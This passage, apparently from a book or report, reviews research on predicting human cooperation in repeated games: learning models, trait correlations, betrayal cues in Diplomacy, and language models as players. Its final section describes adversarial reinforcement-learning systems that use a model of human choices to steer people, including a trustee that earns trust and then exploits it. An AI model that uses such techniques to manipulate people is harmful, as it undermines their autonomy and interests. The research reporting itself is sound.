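Researchers can also predict a population's cooperation round by round from how long people take to decide. *Predicting human cooperation* (Alvarez-Zuzek, Ferrarotti and colleagues, 2024) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for cooperating or defecting builds up until it reaches a limit and triggers the choice. The starting point, limit and speed of this build-up depend on players' experience with several neighbours in earlier rounds. On data not used to fit it, the model explained over 75% of the variation in the distribution of response times in every round, and it closely reproduced the distribution of final earnings. The model needs the history of play up to the previous round, and these tests did not measure whether it can predict a particular player's behaviour.

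### Identical learners who look like different people

Suppose Ben and Carla follow the learning rule with the same parameters, in the game with g = l = 1 and δ = 0.75. At first, each would open by cooperating 46% of the time. In his first three supergames, Ben happens to cooperate and meets cooperative partners, and each relationship lasts four rounds. Carla happens to defect on a cooperator three times, and her partners then defect too. By their fourth supergame, Ben opens by cooperating 88% of the time and Carla 22% of the time. Someone who started watching now would probably call Ben generous and Carla selfish, though they differ only in luck.

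The difference also tends to persist, because Ben's cooperation gives him more chances to earn the payoffs of long-term cooperation, while Carla rarely learns what she could earn by cooperating. This can explain why some participants keep defecting in games where cooperation usually earns more.

Results from models with more than one type of person support this explanation. A model with two types of learners predicted group averages barely more accurately than a model with one. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder predicted individual moves, adding a second type raised accuracy from 79.7% to 87.7% in a model without learning, but only from 87.6% to 88.0% in a model with learning. Much of the apparent difference between types of people could therefore be a difference in experience.

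People may still start out different, since a model with three types assigned somewhat better probabilities to people's moves than a model with one. But this result is a reason to be cautious about inferring a trait from how often someone cooperates. If Carla joined a group where she learned from the other members that cooperating benefits her, she might come to behave like Ben, while a person with a lasting preference for defection would not.

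### The next move

*Predicting Human Cooperation* (Nay and Vorobeychik, 2016) was an early attempt to predict individual moves across many experiments. It combined 168,386 decisions from 30 versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some versions ended at random and others after a fixed number of rounds, and in some, noise occasionally reversed a player's choice. One logistic regression predicted the opening move from the features of the game alone, and another predicted later moves from those features, the round number and both players' most recent moves. Nay and Vorobeychik tested the model on each version after fitting it to the other 29.

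The model predicted 86% of moves after the first round correctly, compared with 62% for a baseline that used average cooperation. The often-quoted 86% excludes opening moves, when there is no history to go on. The model predicted 68% of those correctly, compared with 48% for the baseline.

The best predictor of a player's next move was the same player's previous move. Nay and Vorobeychik don't report how accurate it would be to always predict that people will repeat their previous move, but Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder do for their own, partly overlapping data. Both teams tested their models on people whose choices they had not used for fitting.

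| Method | Next moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Repeat the player's last move | 84.6% |
| Learning model, everyone alike | 87.6% |
| Learning model, three types of people | 88.3% |
| Eleven fixed strategies, fitted separately to each game | 88.2% |
| Gradient boosting | 90.9% |

Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, made 41% fewer errors in predicting individual players' moves than a rule that always predicts a player will repeat their last move. Every method gets most of its accuracy from players' tendency to repeat themselves. The repetition rule misses the first defection in a friendly relationship and the first attempt to repair a broken one, so a high overall score doesn't show whether a method can predict the changes that matter most. Scores also depend on the players and the game. On other data, the best model in BehaviorBench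 predicted about 77% of moves correctly after seeing earlier rounds.

### From the next move to a whole relationship

Prediction errors add up over a long relationship. If a model predicts each move correctly 86% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five moves in a row right 47% of the time and ten in a row 22% of the time (0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.22). Even with 90.9% accuracy per move, it would get ten in a row right 39% of the time.

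Errors are not really independent, because some relationships are much easier to predict than others. Suppose a model predicts 99% of moves correctly in half of all relationships and 73% in the other half. Its average is still 86%, but it now predicts ten moves in a row correctly in 47% of relationships. Almost all of these are the easy ones, where a steady pattern continues. In the difficult half, it gets ten in a row right only 4% of the time.

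In these calculations, the model receives the actual outcome after every move. A forecast of the whole relationship has to build on the model's own earlier predictions, as Centaur did when it played whole sessions alone.

In the pooled data, cooperation is much less certain over many rounds than in the next one. After mutual cooperation, each player cooperates again 96.6% of the time. If the players choose independently, both do so with a probability of 93%, and the chance of ten more rounds without a defection is about 50%. The true figure is probably higher, since the average combines very stable pairs with less stable ones. After a round in which only one player defects, both cooperate in the next round only 10% of the time, and both defect 46% of the time.

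The outcome of the first round predicts later cooperation surprisingly well. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data, it explained 58% of the variation in how much individuals cooperated in the rest of a supergame. The payoffs and δ alone explained 19%, and adding them to the first-round outcome increased the variation explained only from 58% to 59%. People later cooperated 91% of the time if both players had cooperated in the first round, about 27% of the time if only one had, and 7% of the time if neither had.

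Nay and Vorobeychik found something similar when they ran their fitted model in an average game. When they forced all the simulated players to cooperate in the first round, 68% of later moves were cooperative, compared with 18% when they forced everyone to defect. But their model predicted opening moves least accurately. Long-run cooperation is therefore easier to predict after seeing the opening moves than from the rules alone, since most of the later play depends on those moves.

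### When players know the last round

Players sometimes know which round is last, as in the ten-round game described earlier. If both expect a defection in that round, they gain nothing by cooperating in the round before it, and the same logic applies back to the first round. By this reasoning, called backward induction, selfish players should never cooperate in a game whose length they know. Real players do cooperate, and earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether they cooperate less as they gain experience.

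*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reanalyses five earlier experiments and reports a new one with students at New York University. The students played up to 30 supergames of either four or eight rounds. The payoffs were either easy (g = 1, l = 1.42) or difficult (g = 2.5, l = 2.83). Under the difficult payoffs, players had more to gain from defecting and more to lose if the other player defected.

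The researchers calculated how likely a partner would have to be to play Grim instead of Always Defect for a player to do equally well with either strategy. In a game with H rounds, that probability is

p = l/(H − 1 + l − g)

The lower it is, the less trust it takes to start cooperating.

| Payoffs and length | Probability needed | First-round cooperation after some practice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, eight rounds | 19% | close to 90% |
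| Difficult, eight rounds | 39% | mostly 40% to 60% |
| Easy, four rounds | 41% | mostly 40% to 60% |
| Difficult, four rounds | 85% | about 20% |

The two games in the middle differ greatly in length, but they require about the same trust and produced about the same first-round cooperation. This counts against the common idea that people cooperate more in longer games because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. Longer games seem to increase cooperation mainly by making a cooperative relationship worth more.

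In the easy eight-round game, players came to cooperate more in the early rounds and less in the late ones. At first, many switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, most adopted threshold strategies, cooperating until a chosen round as long as their partner did too, and defecting from then on. This reduced early defections. But if a partner plans to defect from round seven, the best reply is to defect from round six, so players gradually planned to defect earlier. Among pairs with no defection in the first round, the most common round for the first defection moved about one round earlier for every ten supergames.

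Differences in the length of experiments can explain why earlier studies reached conflicting results. An experiment that stops after ten supergames may mostly record people learning to cooperate early on, while a longer one also records cooperation unravelling from the end. Average cooperation combines the two changes, so it can rise, fall or stay level while both are under way.

Extending the trend in a straight line would also be a mistake, since losing one round of cooperation every ten supergames would end cooperation within 80 supergames. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated longer sessions. After 1,000 simulated supergames of the easy eight-round game, cooperation had fallen to 20% in round four and 1% in round eight, but first-round cooperation can stay above 80% even after long experience. In the other three games, cooperation soon fell below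 10%. These are forecasts for populations, and nobody has tested them in sessions of that length.

The shift also matters for predicting individuals, since a model that learned from beginners would expect the first defection too late in experienced players.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers could collect less human data if language models played these games as people do. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, tested five small open models over 100 rounds, either with a fixed partner or with one that the instructions said changed from round to round. They called the moves "blue" and "yellow" to make the models less likely to recognise the game, and compared the results with an earlier experiment on people.

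| Player | Cooperation with a fixed partner | Cooperation with changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 93% | 88% |
| Phi Mini | 28.0% | 50.0% |

Falcon 7B also cooperated more than 87% of the time in both conditions. Llama 3.1 8B, like Phi Mini, cooperated more when partners changed. This reversed effect is a bigger problem than the high averages. A researcher could correct for a model that always cooperates too much, but would draw the wrong conclusion from Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini about whether keeping the same partner helps.

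This is weak evidence about language models in general. The five models are small and well behind the strongest systems of 2026, and Gao and Raffo apparently ran each condition only once and didn't test for statistical significance. Qwen earned exactly 300 points in both conditions, which is possible only if it and its partner both cooperated in every round, so the experiment doesn't show how Qwen would react to a defection.

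An older experiment, reported in *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), found the opposite tendency. In ten-round games, GPT-4 never cooperated again after its partner defected once, even when the partner cooperated in every later round. People in the sessions described above cooperated about 31% of the time right after a partner defected on them. However, those sessions ended at random, while GPT-4 knew that its game would end after ten rounds, so defecting was a sensible way to earn points.

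GPT-4's willingness to cooperate also depended on the wording of its instructions. When Akata and colleagues told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection, much as people do when given the same information. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round. A researcher could therefore make the same model simulate a forgiving or an unforgiving person by changing one sentence, and would need human data to know which version behaved more like people.

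Language models may also fail to respond to the incentives that matter most to people. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) describes an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates largely regardless of the continuation probability and the reward for cooperating, two of the quantities that determine Δ. A model that stands in for people but ignores these quantities can't predict how people will react to changes in them, whereas a six-parameter model fitted to human choices does so fairly well.

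### When the partner is a language model

People now also play repeated games with language models, and may treat them differently from other people. Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play seven supergames with δ = 0.8. Most played against GPT-5.2 and knew it was an AI. Some of them couldn't communicate with it, some chatted with it before each supergame, and some chatted with it before every round. A fourth group played with other people and chatted before every round.

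Without chat, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. The payoffs give Δ = 0.15. In Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's data on games between people, the median session had 40% cooperation just below that value and 55% just above it. So the participants cooperated about as much as we would expect with a human partner, although GPT-5.2 was much more cooperative than a typical human. It opened with cooperation at least 98% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for the participants. Cooperation broke down in 64% of the supergames, and the human defected first in nearly all of these.

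One chat before the supergame raised participants' cooperation to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. A forecast based only on the payoffs and δ would have been off by about 35 points for the groups that could talk. The experiment had no group of people playing each other without chat, so it can't show whether talking helps more with an AI than with a human. Participants who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but this difference was borderline statistically significant and the two groups came from different universities.

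The researchers also estimated which strategies people used. With chat before every round, the most common strategy was tit for tat against a human and unconditional cooperation against GPT-5.2, each at 40%. But these strategies differ only after someone has defected, and only 16% of the rounds with GPT-5.2 in this condition came after a defection. Many of the people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a reason to retaliate.

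Players' chat messages could partly fill this gap. Players who said they would cooperate as long as their partner did kept their word 94% to 98% of the time. Those who threatened to punish a defection carried out the threat only half the time when their partner defected. These figures combine messages from people and from GPT-5.2, so the rates for people alone may differ. If the pattern holds for people, what they say is a good guide to how they will act while both players are cooperating, but not after their partner defects.

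## Whether traits predict who keeps cooperating

The models in the previous section predicted cooperation from the payoffs, the chance of another round and the players' earlier moves, without any measure of character. A company that has inferred from someone's posts that they are kind or trusting may hope to predict their cooperation more accurately. The inference could help no more than a perfect measurement of the trait would.

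### Single encounters

Social value orientation is the weight a person generally puts on other people's payoffs, like the w in the utility formula for Anna's choice. Researchers often measure it by asking people to choose between hypothetical ways of dividing money, like Anna's two options.

*Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies of games in which individuals gain by defecting but the group benefits if they cooperate. The average correlation between social value orientation and cooperation was 0.30. It was 0.39 in studies that didn't pay participants for their choices and 0.23 in those that did. By the formula in the first section, a correlation of 0.23 is enough to guess correctly 57% of the time whether someone cooperates more than the median person.

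*Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) covers many more traits, 51 in all, across 770 studies. The studies used the five games from the first section and one about sharing a limited resource. The paper corrects its correlations for unreliable measurement, so they estimate how well we could predict behaviour if we knew the trait almost perfectly.

| Trait | Correlation with prosocial behaviour | Correct guesses about the median |
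|---|---|---|
| Social value orientation | 0.26 | 58% |
| Guilt proneness | 0.22 | 57% |
| Honesty-humility (being fair and sincere even when one could exploit others) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Trust in others | 0.14 | 54% |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 54% |
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | 50% |

Social value orientation comes first probably partly because its test resembles the games it predicts, as Thielmann and colleagues point out. Its correlation also varies a lot between studies. They estimate that the true value in a new study could be anywhere from 0 to 0.53.

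These correlations would be even weaker for a model that had to infer the trait first. Social media data correlate with agreeableness at only 0.29 on average, so a model relying on agreeableness inferred from these data would predict prosocial behaviour with a correlation of about 0.03 and guess correctly 51% of the time.

Earlier research cited by Thielmann and colleagues found that people's choices in a game correlate at 0.70 to 0.80 with their choices when they play it again later, and at about 0.40 with their choices in other games. People therefore differ in lasting ways, and the correlations with personality traits are low because personality tests capture only a small part of the difference. A person's behaviour in a different game is usually a better guide to how they will play than any of the 51 traits, although the models in BehaviorBench gained little from such records when predicting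 choices in the prisoner's dilemma.

How much a trait matters also depends on the situation. Honesty-humility correlates with generosity at 0.26 in the dictator game, where nothing stops a player from keeping the money. In the ultimatum game, the correlation is 0.09 for proposers, whose offers can be rejected, and 0.02 for responders, who cannot exploit anybody. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, traits such as honesty-humility and agreeableness predicted cooperation better when the players' interests conflicted more sharply. Competitiveness and Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others for one's own gain, predicted it better when interests conflicted less. Presumably most people cooperate when they have little to lose by it, so the few who still refuse tend to be unusually competitive or manipulative.

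### When cooperation is already in a player's interest

Balliet and colleagues found no difference between the effects of social value orientation in one-shot and repeated games. They had expected a smaller effect in repeated games, where kindness might matter less because a partner who can retaliate also makes exploitation less attractive. Thielmann and colleagues found that repetition generally didn't strengthen the effects of traits linked to reciprocity and self-control, such as forgiveness and impulsivity, though they had few studies of repeated games for most traits.

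However, repeating a game doesn't always make cooperation worthwhile. *Who cooperates in repeated games* (Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand, 2014) separates games in which cooperation can be an equilibrium from one in which it can't. It analyses 278 people, mostly students in the Boston area, who played a series of supergames with δ = 7/8, or eight rounds on average. Cooperating cost a player 2 units and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 units, depending on the group. To imitate real-life misunderstandings, the computer reversed one choice in eight at random, and players couldn't tell whether their partner's had been reversed. When the benefit was 3 units, the only equilibrium was for everyone to always defect, but with the larger benefits players could gain by starting with cooperation.

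Afterwards, each participant played a dictator game, dividing $6 with a stranger who would take part in a later study. About 45% gave something. The researchers compared how givers and non-givers had played in the last four supergames.

| Payoffs | Estimated cooperation of people who gave nothing | Estimated difference for givers |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation can't be an equilibrium | 24% | 16 points more |
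| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 55% | 4 points more |

Only the 16-point difference was statistically significant. Where cooperation could be profitable, people who gave nothing were slightly less likely to use Always Defect, though this result was borderline. That makes sense if selfish players noticed that cooperating earned them more. Most participants also said they cooperated mainly to earn more in the long run, and less to help their partner or do the right thing.

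The evidence for a contrast between the two kinds of game is weaker than it looks in the table. The 4-point estimate has a 95% interval from about −6 to 14 points, so a moderate effect of generosity is still possible. The difference between the two estimates was significant only after the researchers adjusted for characteristics such as age and gender. Only 72 people in three sessions played the game in which cooperation couldn't be an equilibrium.

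Still, the results could explain why repetition made no difference in the meta-analysis. Whether cooperation serves a player's own interest may matter more than whether the game is repeated, and many repeated games give players little reason to cooperate. In the last round of the ten-round game, selfish players have no reason to cooperate.

### A known motive can still leave the choice open

Dreber and colleagues also worked out which strategies would best suit someone with a particular motive. They used a standard formula for a person who strongly dislikes unequal outcomes:

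utility = own payoff − 2 × (amount behind) − 0.6 × (amount ahead)

In the version where cooperating costs 2 units and gives the partner 5, two cooperators each gain 3 and neither is behind, so this person's utility is 3. If she exploits a cooperator, she gains 5 while her partner loses 2, and her utility is 5 − 0.6 × 7, or 0.8. So, unlike a selfish player, she would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. But if her partner defects, her utility is −2 − 2 × 7, or −16, if she cooperates and 0 if she defects too.

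Suppose she plays a single round and believes that her partner will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is better for her if

3q − 16(1 − q) > 0.8q

which requires q to be above 88%. In this experiment, even a partner who always tried to cooperate would succeed only 87.5% of the time, because the computer reversed one choice in eight. She would defect in a single round with the most cooperative partner possible, although we know her motive exactly and it favours mutual cooperation.

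The researchers calculated how well each of eleven strategies would do over whole supergames against the strategies participants used. When the payoffs ruled out cooperation as an equilibrium, someone with this motive would do best by always defecting. With the other payoffs, they would do best by defecting first and then copying their partner's previous move, which hardly anyone did. So this motive doesn't explain why many participants cooperated. To predict the choices of a person who had it, we would also need to know what they expected from their partner.

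### Beliefs about the other player

Gill and Rosokha (2022), in *Beliefs, Learning, and Personality in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, measured personality and expectations. Their 394 participants, all Purdue University students, first answered 52 personality questions. They then played 25 supergames with changing partners and δ = 0.75. At the start of each supergame, a participant chose one of ten strategies, such as tit for tat or Always Defect, and the computer played it for them. The chosen strategy showed how a participant would respond even in situations that never arose during play.

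In the first and last supergames, participants also estimated how many of the others had chosen each strategy, and earned more for accurate estimates. Differences in these beliefs accounted for 36% of the variation in individuals' cooperation in the first supergame and 23% in the last. Payoffs, beliefs, personality, reasoning ability and demographics together accounted for about 45% in the first and 33% in the last. In the last supergame, someone who expected 10 points more cooperation from others chose a strategy that cooperated about 6 points more.

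Participants' strategies may partly have shaped their beliefs, since they stated their beliefs after choosing a strategy and may have assumed that others would choose as they did. This assumption is unlikely to explain the whole link, because 60% of participants thought that at most one in five people had chosen the same strategy as them. Beliefs from the first supergame also helped predict cooperation in later ones, even after accounting for the person's first strategy and later experience.

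Personality mattered much less, and trust was the only trait that consistently predicted cooperation. After the first supergame, a participant one standard deviation above average in trust (more trusting than about 84% of the group) cooperated only about 2 points more than average. Anxiety, cautiousness, kindness and manipulativeness had no reliable effect. By comparison, raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 32 to 48 increased average cooperation by 21 points. This is a difference between groups, and it fits the Δ measure from the previous section, which rises from about −0.07 to 0.36 with the same change in reward.

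Trust didn't predict behaviour in the first supergame, but it seems to have affected how people learned from their partners. If the last partner's strategy cooperated 40 points less than was typical, the researchers estimate that a person one standard deviation below average in trust would cooperate about 5 points less in the next supergame, and a person one standard deviation above average only 1 point less. If the partner cooperated 40 points more than was typical, the less trusting person would cooperate 1 point more and the more trusting person 3 points more. The same history can therefore make two people's behaviour diverge, and a model would miss this if it only added together separate effects of trust and experience.

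These small differences could matter more if similar people play together. When Gill and Rosokha simulated groups sorted by trust, the trusting groups reached high cooperation and the distrustful groups low cooperation. Trust might therefore predict how much a group will come to cooperate much better than how much one member will, though nobody in the experiment played in a sorted group.

Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues report in *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* that a person's social value orientation predicts how much cooperation they expect from others. The correlation between social value orientation and cooperation may therefore come partly from optimism about other players, as well as from concern for them.

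### Intelligence and mistakes

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) studied intelligence and personality in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. According to Gill and Rosokha's summary of the results, agreeable people cooperated more, but the effect didn't last. Cautious people cooperated less, but only when grouped with people of similar conscientiousness. More intelligent people cooperated more because they made fewer mistakes carrying out their strategies.

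Small differences in error rates add up in a long relationship. Suppose two people both intend to cooperate for ten rounds. If each has a 2% chance of defecting by mistake in any round, they have a 67% chance of getting through without a mistake (0.98²⁰). With a 5% error rate, the chance is 36%. So an ability that reduces mistakes might predict long-run cooperation even if it has nothing to do with kindness, especially with an unforgiving partner, such as one who plays Grim.

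Gill and Rosokha also cite a 2018 survey in which Dal Bó and Fréchette found no robust link between personal characteristics and cooperation in games where cooperation can be an equilibrium, though they noted that there was little evidence. The results on trust and intelligence suggest that some links exist but work through learning and skill, so we can't infer them from how generous a person is.

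### Predicting betrayal from conversation

Beliefs and intentions can change during a relationship. A personality test taken at the start can't track those changes, but conversations might. One place to look is Diplomacy, a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Meta's AI system Cicero, described in the next section, later learned to play it.

Seven players each control a European power and try to capture territory. Every turn begins with negotiations, mostly in private between two players. Everyone then submits written orders, which take effect at the same time. There are no dice. When units fight over a territory, the larger force wins, and the defender wins ties. A unit can support an attack instead of moving, even an attack by another player. Players can rarely win battles alone, so they need allies. But winning alone is more prestigious than sharing a victory, which gives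 allies a reason to turn on each other.

Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. A season lasted nine days on average, so an alliance of ten seasons lasted about three months. The researchers could see from players' orders who helped or attacked whom, so they didn't have to rely on what players said about their relationships.

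They looked for established alliances, in which both players had helped each other over at least three seasons, and counted a betrayal if the alliance ended in at least two hostile acts. They then matched each betrayal with an alliance of similar length, at a similar point in the game, that never ended this way. They used only messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim still appeared to trust the betrayer. In one such exchange, Austria warmly thanked Germany for a proposed plan, then immediately invaded German territory.

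Future betrayers wrote more positively and slightly more politely than their victims, and they used fewer words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter". Lasting alliances did not show these imbalances. The researchers suggest that betrayers may be overcompensating with their positive tone, and that they have less reason to plan because they know the alliance will end.

The evidence is much stronger for positive tone (p = 0.008) than for planning (p = 0.03) or politeness (p = 0.09). Niculae and colleagues examined more than a dozen features of the messages, so one or two results as weak as those for planning and politeness could easily occur by chance.

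They also report that a model using such cues anticipated betrayal better than the players did. But players are easy to outperform in this sample, because a player who saw the attack coming would probably have stopped helping or attacked first, and so wouldn't be counted as the victim. The sample therefore consists largely of betrayals that players missed.

We can roughly estimate how well the cues predict betrayal. Niculae and colleagues released a dataset of 500 sequences of interactions, which suggests about 250 betrayals and as many lasting alliances. If the test for positive tone used one value per betrayal, its p-value corresponds to an average imbalance of about 0.17 standard deviations. If the values also follow a bell curve, a rule based on this imbalance would correctly tell betrayals from lasting alliances about 53% of the time. Combining tone, planning and politeness would raise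 this to about 55% if the three cues were independent. A model that also tracks how the cues change from season to season might do better, since sudden changes in the balance were another sign of betrayal.

As with rare traits, a warning from such a rule is less likely to be right when betrayal is less common. The researchers put the chance of betrayal at 23% for players who have helped each other for ten or more seasons. If the rule is right 55% of the time for both kinds of alliance, a warning raises that chance only to 27%. The length of the alliance is more informative, because the chance that a friendship ends is 35% after only two seasons.

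These predictions are about particular pairs of players, not the players' traits. Someone who betrays an ally in Diplomacy may be loyal to friends and colleagues, since the game rewards betrayal and everybody knows it. If the messages reveal anything, it is probably an intention the player formed recently. A program would have to keep reading them as the relationship develops, and an outsider would also have to work out which player might betray the other.

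### Months and years later

Some evidence links behaviour in games to behaviour outside them. Dreber and colleagues cite a study by Benz and Meier (2008), in which people who gave more in a dictator game also gave more to charity. In another, Franzen and Pointner (2013) sent money to people who had played a dictator game months or years earlier, using envelopes that seemed misaddressed. Those who had been more generous in the game were more likely to return the money.

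The envelope study suggests that a short game can measure a difference between people that lasts for years. But returning a stranger's money, much like giving in the dictator game, is a single act that brings no later reward. Staying loyal to a business partner may bring later rewards, so predicting who returns the money doesn't show that we could predict who stays loyal.

Dreber and colleagues looked for a link in the opposite direction, asking participants how often in the previous six months they had done things like helping a colleague who had made a mistake. People who reported more help for those close to them gave more in the dictator game, but participants' answers didn't predict cooperation in the repeated games where cooperation could be an equilibrium. The study relied on self-reported kindness, and the games lasted minutes. A better test would measure traits first, then follow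 pairs of people for months as they depend on each other, recording what each expects of the other and what happens after one lets the other down.

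## Steering people with a learned model of their choices

To steer someone, you have to predict how they would respond to each thing you might do, not only what they would do if left alone. You also have to plan ahead, because a trick that works now can spoil later ones. A computer can find such a plan by trial and error, but it may need hundreds of thousands of attempts, far more than volunteers would sit through. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, solved this problem by letting the computer practise on a model trained to imitate people's choices.

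### Training on a stand-in

The researchers start with records of people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and use them to train a learner model, a network that imitates people's choices. Theirs is a recurrent neural network, which keeps a short list of numbers, called its internal state, and updates it on every trial:

x_t = f(x_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, r_{t−1}, o_t)

Here x is the internal state, a is the person's last choice, r is the reward they got for it, and o is what they now see on the screen. The softmax rule turns the state into a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts f to make −ln(p) as small as possible for the choices people made, as with Centaur.

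Next, the researchers freeze the learner model, so that it goes on behaving like the people in the data whatever happens to it. They then train a second system, the adversary, by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The adversary controls part of the task, such as which choices pay off, and it earns points when the learner model does what the researchers have chosen as the goal. In two of the three experiments, they trained it to estimate the value of every option b in every situation s:

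Q(s, b) = points earned now + the best Q available in the next situation

Later points count as much as immediate ones, so an adversary that picks the option with the highest Q will give up points early if that earns it more later.

Finally, the adversary plays against people it has never played before. These people make all the choices, while the learner model only tracks them and updates its internal state. The adversary uses that state to select its next action.

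The internal state takes the place of a trait estimate in the chain of inference, prediction and steering, although nobody names a trait. Everyone starts with the same state and the same f, so two people's states differ only because of what they have done and experienced. The state may capture that one player returns to an option soon after a disappointment, or that another has become wary. *Supplementary Information for Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* reports that a state of three numbers was enough for the trust task and ten for people's choices between two options.

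Hula (2020) used the same trust task to measure named characteristics, analysing the play of 784 people aged 14 to 25 with a model whose parameters are meant to describe each player's social character. The adversary doesn't need such a description. In the section on repeated games, Ben and Carla had identical parameters but different luck, and an observer could easily have mistaken the result for a difference in character. That mistake doesn't matter to someone who only wants to influence their next few moves. But the internal state is also little help in predicting what Ben or Carla would do in another setting.

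### Hiding half the rewards

In the first experiment, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so neither was better overall. Its goal was to make people prefer one square, the target.

The researchers trained the learner model on earlier data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time on average. They compared this with the 50% expected from people with no preference, rather than with a group that received rewards at random. A slight general preference for one side of the screen could therefore explain some of the 20-point difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

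The adversary managed this mostly through timing. Suppose the learner model gives someone a 90% chance of choosing the target next. A reward placed on the target will probably reach them, while one placed on the other square will probably go unseen. If the adversary could time every reward this well, the person would receive an average of 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards but only 2.5 of the other square's 25, which would give them good reason to think the target was better. Their average total would be 25 rewards, the same as for someone choosing at random, so a person can be steered this way without earning less.

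In simulations, the adversary typically began by rewarding the target several times in a row. Once the learner model had settled on the target, the adversary used up the other square's rewards and rewarded the target only occasionally, which was enough to maintain the preference. When the learner model switched away, the adversary rewarded the target more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to try the other square once, get no reward and return immediately to the target. With these players, the adversary placed a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

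### More mistakes from the same task

The second experiment tested self-control. Participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for nine out of ten of them and hold back for the rest. The adversary decided when the rare shapes appeared, and its goal was to cause as many mistakes as possible without changing the number of rare shapes.

After training the learner model on 770 people, the researchers tested 139 others. They made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the rare shapes came at random. The difference is statistically reliable but amounts to about two extra errors in 350 trials.

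Here the adversary received no information about the person it was playing. It relied on people's general tendency to make more mistakes on the rare shapes later in the task, presumably because they get tired or bored. It therefore placed more of these shapes towards the end, but not all of them, since a dense cluster would have put people on their guard. Knowing how a population responds was enough to produce the effect, without accurate predictions about individuals.

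### Earning trust and spending it

The third experiment comes closest to long-run cooperation. It used a ten-round trust game with the participant as investor and the adversary as trustee. In each round, the investor could send up to 20 units, which were tripled, and the trustee then returned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the tripled amount.

The learner model was trained on the choices of 232 people who had played with a trustee that repaid at random. They generally invested more after a high repayment. A trustee trying to make money therefore faces a trade-off, because it loses every unit it returns, but returning too little reduces future investments.

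In an invented example, an investor has 20 units and sends 10. The trustee receives 30 and returns half, which leaves the investor with 25 and the trustee with 15. Encouraged, the investor sends all 20 units in the next round. The trustee receives 60, returns a quarter, and keeps 45. The trustee gave up 15 units with the generous first repayment, but the larger investment more than made up for it.

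The researchers trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings and tested it on 209 people. It repaid investors well at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round, when it had no future investment to protect. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage them to invest more.

This trustee earned significantly more than one that repaid at random. In simulations against the learner model, versions trained with different settings earned roughly 260 to 300 units over the ten rounds. That is about half of the 600 units a trustee could earn by keeping everything from an investor who always sent the full amount. The trustee earned slightly less against real people than in simulation.

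Repaying at random is a weak strategy, though. A simple rule, such as returning half until round seven and nothing afterwards, might have exploited people nearly as well. The experiment shows that a machine can learn to build trust and then abuse it without being told how. It is less clear how much the machine gained from tracking each investor's state.

A second adversary, tested on 155 people, had the goal of making the two players' total earnings equal. Within a single round in which the investor sends i units, the players end up equal if the trustee returns

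r = 2i − 10

For example, if the investor sends 10 units, the trustee should return 10 of its 30, so that both finish with 20. If the investor sends all 20, the trustee should return 30, so that both finish with 30. If the investor sends less than 5, the investor finishes ahead even if the trustee returns nothing. The fairness-seeking adversary therefore also had to win people's trust first, and like the profit-seeking one, it made large early repayments to investors who sent little. Later, it repaid more when they sent more. The gap between the investor's and trustee's earnings was significantly smaller than with either the profit-seeking trustee or the random one.

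So the same learner model can serve opposite ends, and the two trustees may look alike at the start. An investor who receives a generous repayment in round two can't tell which trustee she is dealing with. The same problem arose with the prosocial and strategic players, but here the partner whose motive is hidden is a machine.

### Why the adversary needed human data

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary on Q-learners, simple programs that estimate how much reward each square gives and update that estimate after each outcome. Psychologists often use such programs as models of human learning, so an adversary that exploits them might also work on people.

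| Adversary trained on | Target chosen by Q-learners | Target chosen by the human-trained learner model |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learners | 73.4% | 58.1% |
| Human choices | 55.2% | 76.4% |

Each adversary was good at steering the kind of player it had been trained on and poor at steering the other. When steering the human-trained model, the adversary trained on Q-learners scored about 8 points above the 50% expected by chance, while the one trained on that model scored 26 points above. The second column comes from simulations, so nobody has shown that the adversary trained on Q-learners would do as badly with real people.

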